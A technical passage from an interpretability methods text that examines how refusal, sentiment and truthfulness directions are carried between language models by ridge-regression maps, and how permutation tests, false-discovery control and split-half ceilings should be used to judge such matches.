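Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by coverage, which is roughly the share of the source direction along which the map's text varies enough to teach the map anything. Let $a_i$ be the component of $r_A$ along the $i$-th principal axis of A's activations on the fitting prompts, and let $f_i = s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ be the shrinkage factor of the ridge penalty, as before. The coverage score is

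$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2 f_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

It is close to 1 if the direction lies along axes where the fitting prompts vary a lot, and close to 0 if they hardly vary along it. Computing it requires no labels from the target model.

Their proposition assumes that B's activations really are a linear function of A's plus noise, $h_B = T h_A + b + \varepsilon$, on both the fitting prompts and the prompts that define the direction. The noise must average zero whatever A's activation is. Apart from noise, ridge regression then keeps a fraction $f_i$ of the direction along each axis and loses $1-f_i$. Since $f_i^2 + (1-f_i)^2$ is at most 1, the lost part of $r_A$ has length of at most $\|r_A\|\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Applying $T$ to it can stretch it by at most $\|T\|$, the largest stretch that $T$ applies to any vector. The angle $\theta$ between the expected carried and native directions therefore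 satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|T\|\,\|r_A\|}{\|T r_A\|}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and measures how much less $T$ stretches this direction than the one it stretches most. Nobody can compute it from the source model alone, and the bound on the angle depends strongly on it. At 0.88, the value for the ordinary questions, the bound is 28° if $\kappa$ = 1 and 72° if $\kappa$ = 2, and there is no bound if $\kappa$ is above about 2.1. At 0.995, the angle is at most 12° even if $\kappa$ = 2.

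Over 3,500 refusal runs, coverage and recovery had a rank correlation of 0.67. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. Most of this correlation comes from differences between kinds of fitting text. When the fitting text is always ordinary questions, coverage has almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well different pairs of models do. Armstrong and colleagues expected this, because $\kappa$ depends on the pair.

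When coverage is low, a failed transfer is weak evidence about whether the models share the concept, because the map could not have learned where the direction should go. High coverage is much harder to interpret, because the score depends only on A's activations and the penalty. Shuffling the pairing while keeping the penalty would make the map useless but leave coverage exactly the same.

### Coverage of a real correspondence, or a class difference?

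Armstrong and colleagues interpret the rise from 54 to 102% as the map covering more of a linear correspondence that already existed between the models. The rise could instead come from the added prompts belonging to two classes. As derived earlier, a map can carry the difference between the classes in one model onto the difference in the other, even when the models share nothing else about those prompts.

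The proposition can't distinguish between these, because the linear relation $T$ it assumes could carry only one feature from A to B. Suppose that B's activation depended on A's only through whether the prompt is harmful. If the harmful and harmless classes are well separated, this dependence is close to a linear relation whose output always lies along $r_B$. The proposition's assumption would then hold approximately, and adding harmful and harmless prompts would raise both coverage and recovery.

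Some other results fit the class explanation well. Sixteen prompts per class are enough, and the target's own activations on those 32 prompts already contain nearly all of its refusal direction. Their difference of means has 97% of the native effect. Their top principal component, which needs labels only to choose its sign, has 92%. The map therefore didn't need A to find the axis. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that transferring the refusal direction saves no labelling, but argue that the transfer still shows that the mechanism corresponds. That claim seems too strong for the map with the added prompts.

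The prompts from other datasets fit both accounts. They add coverage, and they also come in a harmful and a harmless class. The class explanation might account slightly better for why 512 of them did worse than 32 prompts from the tested collections, at nearly the same coverage. A map that learned the difference between BeaverTails and Dolly would carry the direction to something close to B's usual refusal axis but not identical to it. (Average coverage could hide differences between pairs, so this is only a hint.)

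However, the 54% came from a map fitted to text without such a mixture of classes. If a map fitted to ordinary questions can recover half of the effect, some correspondence clearly exists, and it would be odd if it did not extend to harmful requests. The figure also depends on comparing directions at a single strength. Over the whole range of strengths, the same map recovered 67%.

The sentiment probe provides even better evidence. When it was carried into the target model by a map fitted on ordinary questions, its accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 89.5% for the target's native probe. Adding ten unlabelled film reviews to the map's text brought the carried probe within about 4 points of the native probe. A probe built in the target from ten labelled reviews was about 13 points worse than the native probe. Ten reviews don't contain enough information to rebuild the target's axis, so most of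 the information in the carried probe must have come from the source model and the ordinary questions.

The test suggested earlier shuffles the added prompts within classes and leaves the ordinary questions correctly paired. It would show how much the rise in refusal depends on individual prompts, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report it. They used shuffled pairings as a baseline for how well maps predict activations and for how similar two models' activations are overall, but not for recovery.

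If recovery fell back towards 54%, the match between individual harmful prompts would matter, which would support their account. If it stayed near 102%, which the algebra makes more likely, the shared classes alone would be enough to explain the rise. The rise would then be no evidence for the correspondence, though the correspondence could still exist.

A test of the correspondence itself would have to measure how well the map predicts within a class, for example by computing R² on new harmful prompts alone, with their own average as the baseline. A map that had learned only the difference between classes would score about zero. If adding harmful prompts to the fit also raised this within-class R², the map would have learned how the two models distinguish one harmful request from another.

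### Maps fitted on neutral text

Sadeghi and Becker avoid this ambiguity by fitting their maps only to Wikipedia sentences. Their directions come from true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions or from positive and negative Yelp reviews, and they score the directions on other questions and reviews. Some Wikipedia sentences will still express the concept, for example by describing a film that critics praised or hated, but nobody has divided the text into two classes that the map could pick up as its main feature.

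Three models form six ordered pairs, so testing two concepts on each pair gives twelve comparisons. In all twelve, the carried probe kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. The carried steering vector kept 44 to 93% of the native steering effect. In 11 of the comparisons, this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

Before the evaluation, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a share of at least 80% as strong sharing and one below 50% as weak. By these rules, only the probe was strongly shared in one comparison, both the probe and the steering vector were strongly shared in two, and the other nine comparisons were inconclusive. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the difference between probing and steering as a tendency. This caution is appropriate because the twelve comparisons are far from independent. Each model takes part in eight of them, so a peculiarity of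 one model can affect most of the results.

Part of the difference also comes from the measure. A probe's accuracy, measured here by how well it ranks prompts, can't exceed 1. Suppose the native probe reaches 0.97. If the two classes have normally distributed scores with equal variance, their averages are 2.66 standard deviations apart. A carried probe with only 70% of that separation would still reach 0.91, which is 86% of the native probe's above-chance performance. When Sadeghi and Becker compared separations instead, the carried probes kept 65 to 79% of the native probes' separation, and the probe transferred better than the steering vector in 9 of 12 comparisons rather than 11.

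The map may also explain the weaker steering. Its R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on new Wikipedia text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the concept texts. Sadeghi and Becker's rules allowed them to conclude that two models shared neither the probe nor the steering vector only if the map's R² on the concept texts was at least 80% of its value on neutral text. No pair met this condition, so no result could have counted as evidence that a pair shared neither. Other studies could adopt the same rule to avoid mistaking a bad map for a missing concept.

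The low R² also lowers the cosine expected from arbitrary labels. By the earlier formula, this floor is $\sqrt{R^2}$, which here lies between 0.36 and 0.69. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the carried difference of means had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.81 with the native one. The ranges overlap, so the cosines alone are modest evidence. Sadeghi and Becker built a null distribution by shuffling only the source's labels. The 95th percentile of the resulting cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, so in some pairs a direction computed from meaningless labels and then carried over could still be fairly close to the target's own.

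The probing results are more convincing because a map fitted on neutral text, with labels from the source model alone, can't easily produce by chance a probe that ranks new texts almost as well as the target model's own probe. Results with ordinary questions are similar. Armstrong and colleagues used different models and fitting text, and their carried sentiment probe kept about 80% of the native probe's above-chance accuracy. Neither study rules out that the carried probe detects a related property instead. For example, a carried "truthfulness" probe might detect whether an answer sounds like a popular misconception, as TruthfulQA's false answers often do.

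A third concept from the same paper shows why a transfer ratio needs a random control even when the test text is well separated from the text used for fitting. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models about 4,000 facts, many of them obscure, and computed a direction for "unknown" from questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts. Steering along this direction makes the model say "I don't know" more often. They computed the directions on one half of the questions and steered on the other, and again fitted the maps on Wikipedia.

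A random direction with the same side effects also raised the share of "I don't know" replies on questions that a model had answered wrongly and was uncertain about.

| Source and target | Rise with the native direction | Rise with the carried direction | Rise with a random direction | Share of the native effect | Share after subtracting the random rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to LLaMA | 44 points | 13 points | 7 points | 30% | 17% |
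| Gemma to LLaMA | 44 points | 14 points | 7 points | 32% | 20% |
| LLaMA to Qwen | 30 points | 12 points | 9 points | 40% | 14% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 30 points | 24 points | 9 points | 79% | 71% |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 18 points | 10 points | 1 point | 57% | 54% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 18 points | 7 points | 1 point | 40% | 36% |

The last column is a rough calculation from their figures, and the result for a single random direction is noisy. Still, the direction carried from LLaMA to Qwen did barely better than a random one, which readers can't tell from the 40% alone. The probes for this concept kept 89 to 96% of the target's above-chance performance, so once again reading the concept transferred better than steering with it.

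### Changing the text behind the direction

These studies mostly change the text used to fit the map and keep the text used to define the concept direction the same. Armstrong and colleagues took all harmless instructions from Alpaca, whether for defining the refusal direction, extending the map or testing the result. They took all harmful instructions from the same five collections. Prompts from BeaverTails and Dolly replaced only those used for the map. Any difference in style between Alpaca and the harmful collections could therefore be part of the direction in every model.

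Even within one model, a direction can depend noticeably on the text used to compute it. In their main experiments, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the probe on up to 120 words of a review but steered on only the first 24 words, followed by the opening of a sentence about the experience. They then repeated the analysis with the short version for both. Besides the difference of means, they tested directions adjusted for how activations vary within each class, which make better probes. One such direction had 76 to 100% of the difference of means' effect on sentiment in the main experiments, depending on the model, but only 22 to 54% with the short version for both. For truthfulness in Gemma, dropping the instruction in front of the question and changing one separator cut the effect of the difference of means by about two thirds.

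They made these changes only within models and didn't test the truthfulness directions on a second dataset. They cite earlier work in which truthfulness probes trained on one dataset generalised poorly to others. If probes can fail to generalise within a single model, a match between two models on one dataset can't show that the models share a general direction for truth.

A stricter comparison would compute A's direction from one pair of datasets and B's from another, and fit the map on a third kind of text. The baseline for the resulting cosine should be the cosine between the directions that B's own activations give on the two pairs, because a perfect map would carry A's direction exactly onto B's direction for A's datasets. If B's two directions have a cosine of only 0.6, a carried direction that also reaches 0.6 has lost nothing in the transfer, and the disagreement comes from differences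 in what the datasets measure.

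## Significance tests for a claimed match

In the earlier example, a refusal direction reached a cosine of 0.96 on new prompts, while arbitrary groupings of the topics typically reached 0.94. Whether 0.96 is unusual depends on how much the cosine varies from one arbitrary grouping to the next. A permutation test measures this variation by repeating the whole comparison on many random shuffles of the data.

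### Building the test

1. Choose the null hypothesis and the shuffle that imitates it, such as a shuffled pairing or the same shuffled labels in both models.
2. Set aside prompts for scoring, and run the analysis once on the real data. Call the result $s_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Shuffle the data in a new random order.
4. Refit the map if the pairing has changed. Then redo every choice that used the shuffled data, such as the penalty, the layer and the token position.
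5. Score the result on the held-out prompts with the same measure. If the score uses labels, these prompts need shuffled labels too.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are $K$ shuffled scores $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(K)}$, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K + 1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements. If the null hypothesis is true, the real arrangement is interchangeable with the shuffled ones, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$. The chance that $p$ is 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%, which Gröger and colleagues prove for any similarity score. Without the 1, $p$ would be 0 whenever no shuffle scored as high as the real data, and no finite number of shuffles can justify a $p$ of 0.

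Refitting the map a thousand times sounds expensive, but for ridge regression with a fixed penalty it is cheap. Applying the ridge solution to $r_A$ gives

$$M r_A = Y_c^\top w, \qquad w = X_c (X_c^\top X_c + \lambda I)^{-1} r_A$$

so the carried direction is a weighted sum of B's centred activations, with one weight per prompt. Shuffling the pairing only changes which prompt gets which weight. Choosing the penalty again costs more, because it requires the map's prediction errors, and a rotation needs a new singular value decomposition for every shuffle.

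For the refusal example with $K$ = 999, suppose the researcher originally picked the layer with the highest refusal cosine. The counts in this table are made up, but they show how much the answer can depend on the shuffle.

| What the researcher shuffles | Shuffles that reach 0.96 | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of individual prompts | 0 | 0.001 |
| Labels of whole topics, at the layer chosen for refusal | 35 | 0.036 |
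| Labels of whole topics, choosing the layer again each time | 180 | 0.181 |

The seemingly decisive result in the first row shows only that refusal is not random. The second comparison favors refusal because it includes a search for refusal but not for the shuffled labels. The third comparison is the fairest, and it gives no real evidence that refusal matches better than an arbitrary grouping of topics.

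The $p$-value also has some random error. For 0.036 the standard error is about 0.006, so another 999 shuffles could easily give 0.03 or 0.045. A result this close to the threshold is worth checking with more shuffles.

### The limit set by the number of shuffles

A test with $K$ shuffles can't give a $p$-value below $1/(K+1)$. *Fair Fact-Checking* fits rotations between languages within a single model and compares each one with three rotations fitted on shuffled pairs. The real rotation beat all three in each of the eight models tested. With three shuffles, though, the $p$-value can't be below 0.25, so none of the eight results is significant by itself.

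The paper reports z-scores instead, which range from 1.83 to 8.13. The standard deviation used to calculate them comes from only three scrambled scores. A t-distribution accounts for that and gives a $p$-value of about 0.01 for 8.13 and about 0.13 for 1.83. With a normal curve, the $p$-value for 8.13 would be about 2 in 10 quadrillion. Even the t-distribution values assume that the scrambled scores are normally distributed, and three scores are too few to confirm that.

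The eight results together are more convincing. If the pairing made no difference and the results were independent, the chance that all eight would beat their three scrambles would be 1 in 65,536. The models share the same claims, so the results are not fully independent, but the differences are also large, at 0.12 to 0.36 in AUROC. The correct pairing probably matters, but a few hundred scrambles per model would have shown this without assuming independence.

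A test at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend 200 or more. In their simulations, the 5% threshold stabilized after about 50 shuffles, but scores based on it took 100 to 200 to stabilize. Testing many concepts can require far more shuffles.

### Repeating the search inside every shuffle

Gröger and colleagues developed their version of the test for comparing whole sets of activations, where two kinds of inflation occur together. One comes from width. If two unrelated models have independent coordinates of unit variance, the squared entries of the sample covariance between them add up to $d_A d_B/(n-1)$ on average, even though every true covariance is zero. The chance level of linear CKA therefore grows with $d/n$, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in their main comparison. With equal variance on every axis, the earlier approximation for CKA would put the chance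 level between about 0.16 and 0.89 across that range, and uneven variance would make it lower.

Scores based on neighbours hardly have this problem. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each model and computes the share that appears in both lists. For $n$ inputs, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

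The other inflation comes from reporting the most similar pair of layers. To correct for it, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the inputs. For each shuffle, they apply the same order to every layer of one model, recompute the similarity of every layer pair and keep the highest. They then compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Using one order for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. Shuffling each layer separately would make the layer pairs' scores more independent than they really are, and so raise the shuffled maxima too much.

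Correcting each layer pair separately before taking the maximum still leaves the highest score inflated, as simulations with unrelated layers have shown. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, and about 51 of them would exceed their own 5% thresholds by chance.

Besides the $p$-value, they report a calibrated score. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the real and shuffled scores taken together, and 1 is the highest possible score, then

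$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and any match that often arises by chance scores 0. The calibrated score for the last row of the refusal table would be 0.

The same method works for directions. For each shuffle, the tester fits a map at every layer, carries the direction across, and records the highest cosine over all layers and token positions. With shuffled labels, however, the chance level differs between layers. It falls from about 0.80 in the early layers to 0.57 at the last, by the earlier calculation from Armstrong and colleagues' data, so the highest shuffled cosine will usually come from an early layer. A refusal cosine of 0.75 at the last layer would then look ordinary, although it is well above the chance level for that layer.

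One way to put layers on a common scale is to replace each cosine with its rank among all the scores for the same layer, then take the best rank over layers, both for the real data and for every shuffle. Z-scores are simpler, but Gröger and colleagues found that they can mislead when the null distribution is skewed, as it often is for cosines close to 1.

### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this test to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their text. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language-model capability stayed at about 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours but fell to 0.45 for linear CKA. They conclude that the apparent convergence in global geometry largely disappears, but that more capable models increasingly place the same inputs near each other. The distances between those neighbours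 did not match across models.

The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, so the drop to 0.45 is less certain than it would be with 204 independent pairs. If the 12 models are the independent units, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.81. The calibrated data are therefore compatible with both no trend and a fairly strong one.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues disputed the conclusion that only local structure converges. They used the same kind of test, again applying one order to all layers and retaking the maximum in each of 500 shuffles. They object that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, since nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them.

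For a global score that ignores distances, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 model pairs were significant on both this score and nearest-neighbour overlap, and both scores generally rose with model size. They then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour the more the two models disagreed about its length. At a strict setting, where a 1% disagreement in length cuts the credit to 37%, the average calibrated scores fell to about 6% of their original values, and the trend with model size became flatter. They conclude that whether a score uses distances matters more than whether it is local or global, because models agree on which inputs are related at both scales but much less on the distances.

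The evidence for global agreement seems weaker than that. If all distances differ, the link from each input to its nearest neighbour belongs to the minimum spanning tree. Those links touch every input, so they make up at least half of the tree. Two models that agreed only on nearest neighbours would therefore share many tree links. That would help explain why the tree score and nearest-neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.97 across pairs. Scoring only the tree links that don't join an input to its nearest neighbour would test global agreement better.

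Neither result is strong evidence about a direction carried from one model to another by a linear map. Such a map depends on the geometry of the activations, and it could predict badly even if every input had the same neighbours in both models. Both studies also compare language models with vision models and shuffle the pairing, so they test only the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated.

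### Prompts and model pairs that are not independent

A permutation test is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, every shuffled arrangement is as likely as the real one. Prompts built from templates can violate this condition. The 1,500 claims in *Fair Fact-Checking* come from 18 templates, such as "S is the capital of O", and the three most common templates account for 73% of the claims. By the participation-ratio formula, this distribution is equivalent to 4.5 equally common templates.

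Suppose that 256 prompts come from 16 templates, that every prompt from a template has the same label, and that two prompts from one template have a correlation of 0.3 in their activations. If the labels mean nothing, the difference of means is still much noisier than it would be for independent prompts. With $m$ prompts per template and correlation $\rho$, its variance is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 15 \times 0.3 = 5.5$$

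Shuffling individual prompts breaks up the templates, so the test misses the extra variance between templates. It therefore underestimates the size of chance differences and overstates the significance of the observed ones.

Gröger and colleagues recommend a restricted shuffle that preserves such groups. If each template is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, the shuffle reassigns labels to whole templates. If both labels occur within a template, as they do for nearly all the true and false claims in *Fair Fact-Checking*, it reassigns labels within each template. When the test concerns the pairing, shuffling within templates checks whether the models agree on individual claims and not just on which template a claim comes from.

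Shuffling whole groups allows fewer arrangements. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 topics into two equal classes, but only 92,378 distinct results, because swapping the classes reverses both models' directions and leaves the cosine unchanged. With six topics there are only 10 distinct results, so $p$ can't go below 0.1 however many shuffles one runs.

Pairs of models are not independent either. With 11 models there are 110 ordered pairs, and each model belongs to 20 of them. A single model that is unusually easy to steer would raise the results for the ten pairs in which it is the target. Armstrong and colleagues therefore resample models instead of pairs. They draw models at random with replacement, weight each pair by the number of times its source was drawn multiplied by the number of times its target was drawn, and take the weighted average. For example, a pair whose source was drawn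 twice and whose target was drawn three times gets a weight of 6. Repeating this many times gives a 95% interval for the average over pairs.

These intervals are two to three times wider than intervals computed as if the pairs were independent. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 100 refusal pairs contain about as much information as 11 to 25 independent pairs.

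The difference can change a conclusion. For the direction that picks correct ARC answers, the 16% transfer reported earlier has an interval of −23% to 46%. An interval a third as wide would run from about 3% to 26% and exclude zero. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the 11 models come from five families, and models from the same family probably resemble each other. Resampling whole families would account for this, but five families are very few to resample.

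### Testing many concepts

If a researcher tests 100 concepts that have no counterpart in the target model, about five will pass at the 5% level by chance. Researchers commonly correct for this in two ways.

The maximum statistic extends the method for layers to concepts. After each shuffle, the test scores all 100 concepts and keeps only the highest score. A concept counts as matched if its real score exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima. Under the null hypothesis that no concept has a counterpart, the chance of even one false match is then at most about 5%. Each shuffle must apply to all the concepts, so that the scores of related concepts, such as refusal and harmfulness, stay correlated. If many of the 100 are near-duplicates, the threshold will be only slightly higher than for one concept. Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, doesn't account for this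 correlation. It would require a $p$-value of 0.0005 for each concept, and so at least 1,999 shuffles.

The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among those reported. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $j$ at which

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m}\,q$$

where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ the accepted rate. Everything up to that position counts as a match. For example, if the twelfth smallest of 100 $p$-values is 0.005 and $q$ is 0.05, the threshold at that position is 0.006, so at least the first twelve pass. On average, up to one in twenty reported matches may be false. This is reasonable for a survey of many concepts, but if a paper's argument rests on one concept, the maximum statistic is safer. (The method is valid for independent tests and for some kinds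 of positive dependence.)

Too few shuffles can also make this correction fail. You et al. applied it across 204 model pairs with $K$ = 500 shuffles, so the smallest possible $p$-value was 0.002, and no pair could pass unless at least nine reached that value. This didn't matter in their main test, because all 204 pairs passed, but the test would have missed a match confined to a few pairs.

### How large the match is

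When all 204 pairs are significant, the $p$-values don't show which pairs match well, because with enough data even a very weak match has a small $p$-value. A study should therefore also report how far each score is above the null distribution and how close it is to the best score one could expect.

Sonthalia and colleagues found significant matches of very different strengths in two vision encoders. In one encoder trained on labelled images, the direction for a change from two to three dots had an average cosine of 0.04 with the same change in hand gestures. In SigLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, the corresponding direction for dots had a cosine of 0.54 with the change from two to three spheres. Both cosines were significantly higher than those of random pairs. But a direction computed from the gestures, leaving out the pair being scored, reached 0.59 in the first encoder,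 and one computed from the spheres reached 0.77 in SigLIP. The dot directions therefore reached about 7% of the achievable cosine in the first encoder and 70% in SigLIP.

For a carried direction, the split-half cosine described earlier gives such a ceiling. It should be averaged over many random splits of B's labelled prompts, with prompts from the same template kept in the same half. In the example with 256 prompts, it was about 0.76.

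Since each half has only half the prompts, this understates how well two full-sized sets would agree. Doubling the prompts halves the noise, which turns a split-half cosine $c$ into

$$c_{\text{full}} = \frac{2c}{1+c}$$

or 0.86 in the example. This is the right ceiling when A's direction and B's direction come from separate sets of 256 prompts. If both come from the same prompts, they share noise, and the carried direction can have a much higher cosine.

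A carried direction's cosine with the native one can also exceed 0.86 if the carried direction is less noisy, for example because A had more labelled prompts. The limit is then $\sqrt{0.86}$, or 0.93, the cosine between B's noisy direction and the one that unlimited prompts would give.

We can then express the size of the match as a share of the distance from chance to the ceiling. If the carried direction has a cosine of 0.80, arbitrary topic groupings have a median cosine of 0.70, and the ceiling is 0.86, the match covers $(0.80 - 0.70)/(0.86 - 0.70)$, or 63%, of that distance.

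Recovery uses the native effect as its ceiling, but the measurement of that effect is noisy. Armstrong and colleagues measure it on 64 harmless prompts. If the model refuses half of them, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. They repeat the experiment with five seeds but use the same 64 prompts each time, so averaging over seeds doesn't remove the error from the choice of prompts. For a single pair of models, a recovery of 90% could easily be indistinguishable from 100%. Steering with a second native direction, computed from new prompts, would show how much recovery varies without any transfer between models.

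Showing that the carried direction matches refusal in particular takes a separate test, because neither the distance above chance nor the ceiling shows this. One way is to compute native directions in B for many concepts, including close neighbours such as harmfulness, disapproval and apology, and rank them by cosine with the carried refusal direction. Refusal should come first. Among 50 concepts, this would happen by chance one time in 50 if all were equally likely to rank first. But ranking first among unrelated concepts means little, so the margin over the closest neighbour matters more than the number of concepts. If refusal scores 0.60 and harmfulness 0.57, one should resample the prompts, again keeping templates together, and count how often refusal still comes first.

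The test should also rank all 50 directions carried over from A by their cosine with B's refusal direction. If the map sends almost every direction towards it, B's refusal direction will be the top match for A's refusal direction, but also for A's directions about cooking or grammar. The reverse ranking would expose this, because A's refusal direction would be no closer to B's than many of the others.
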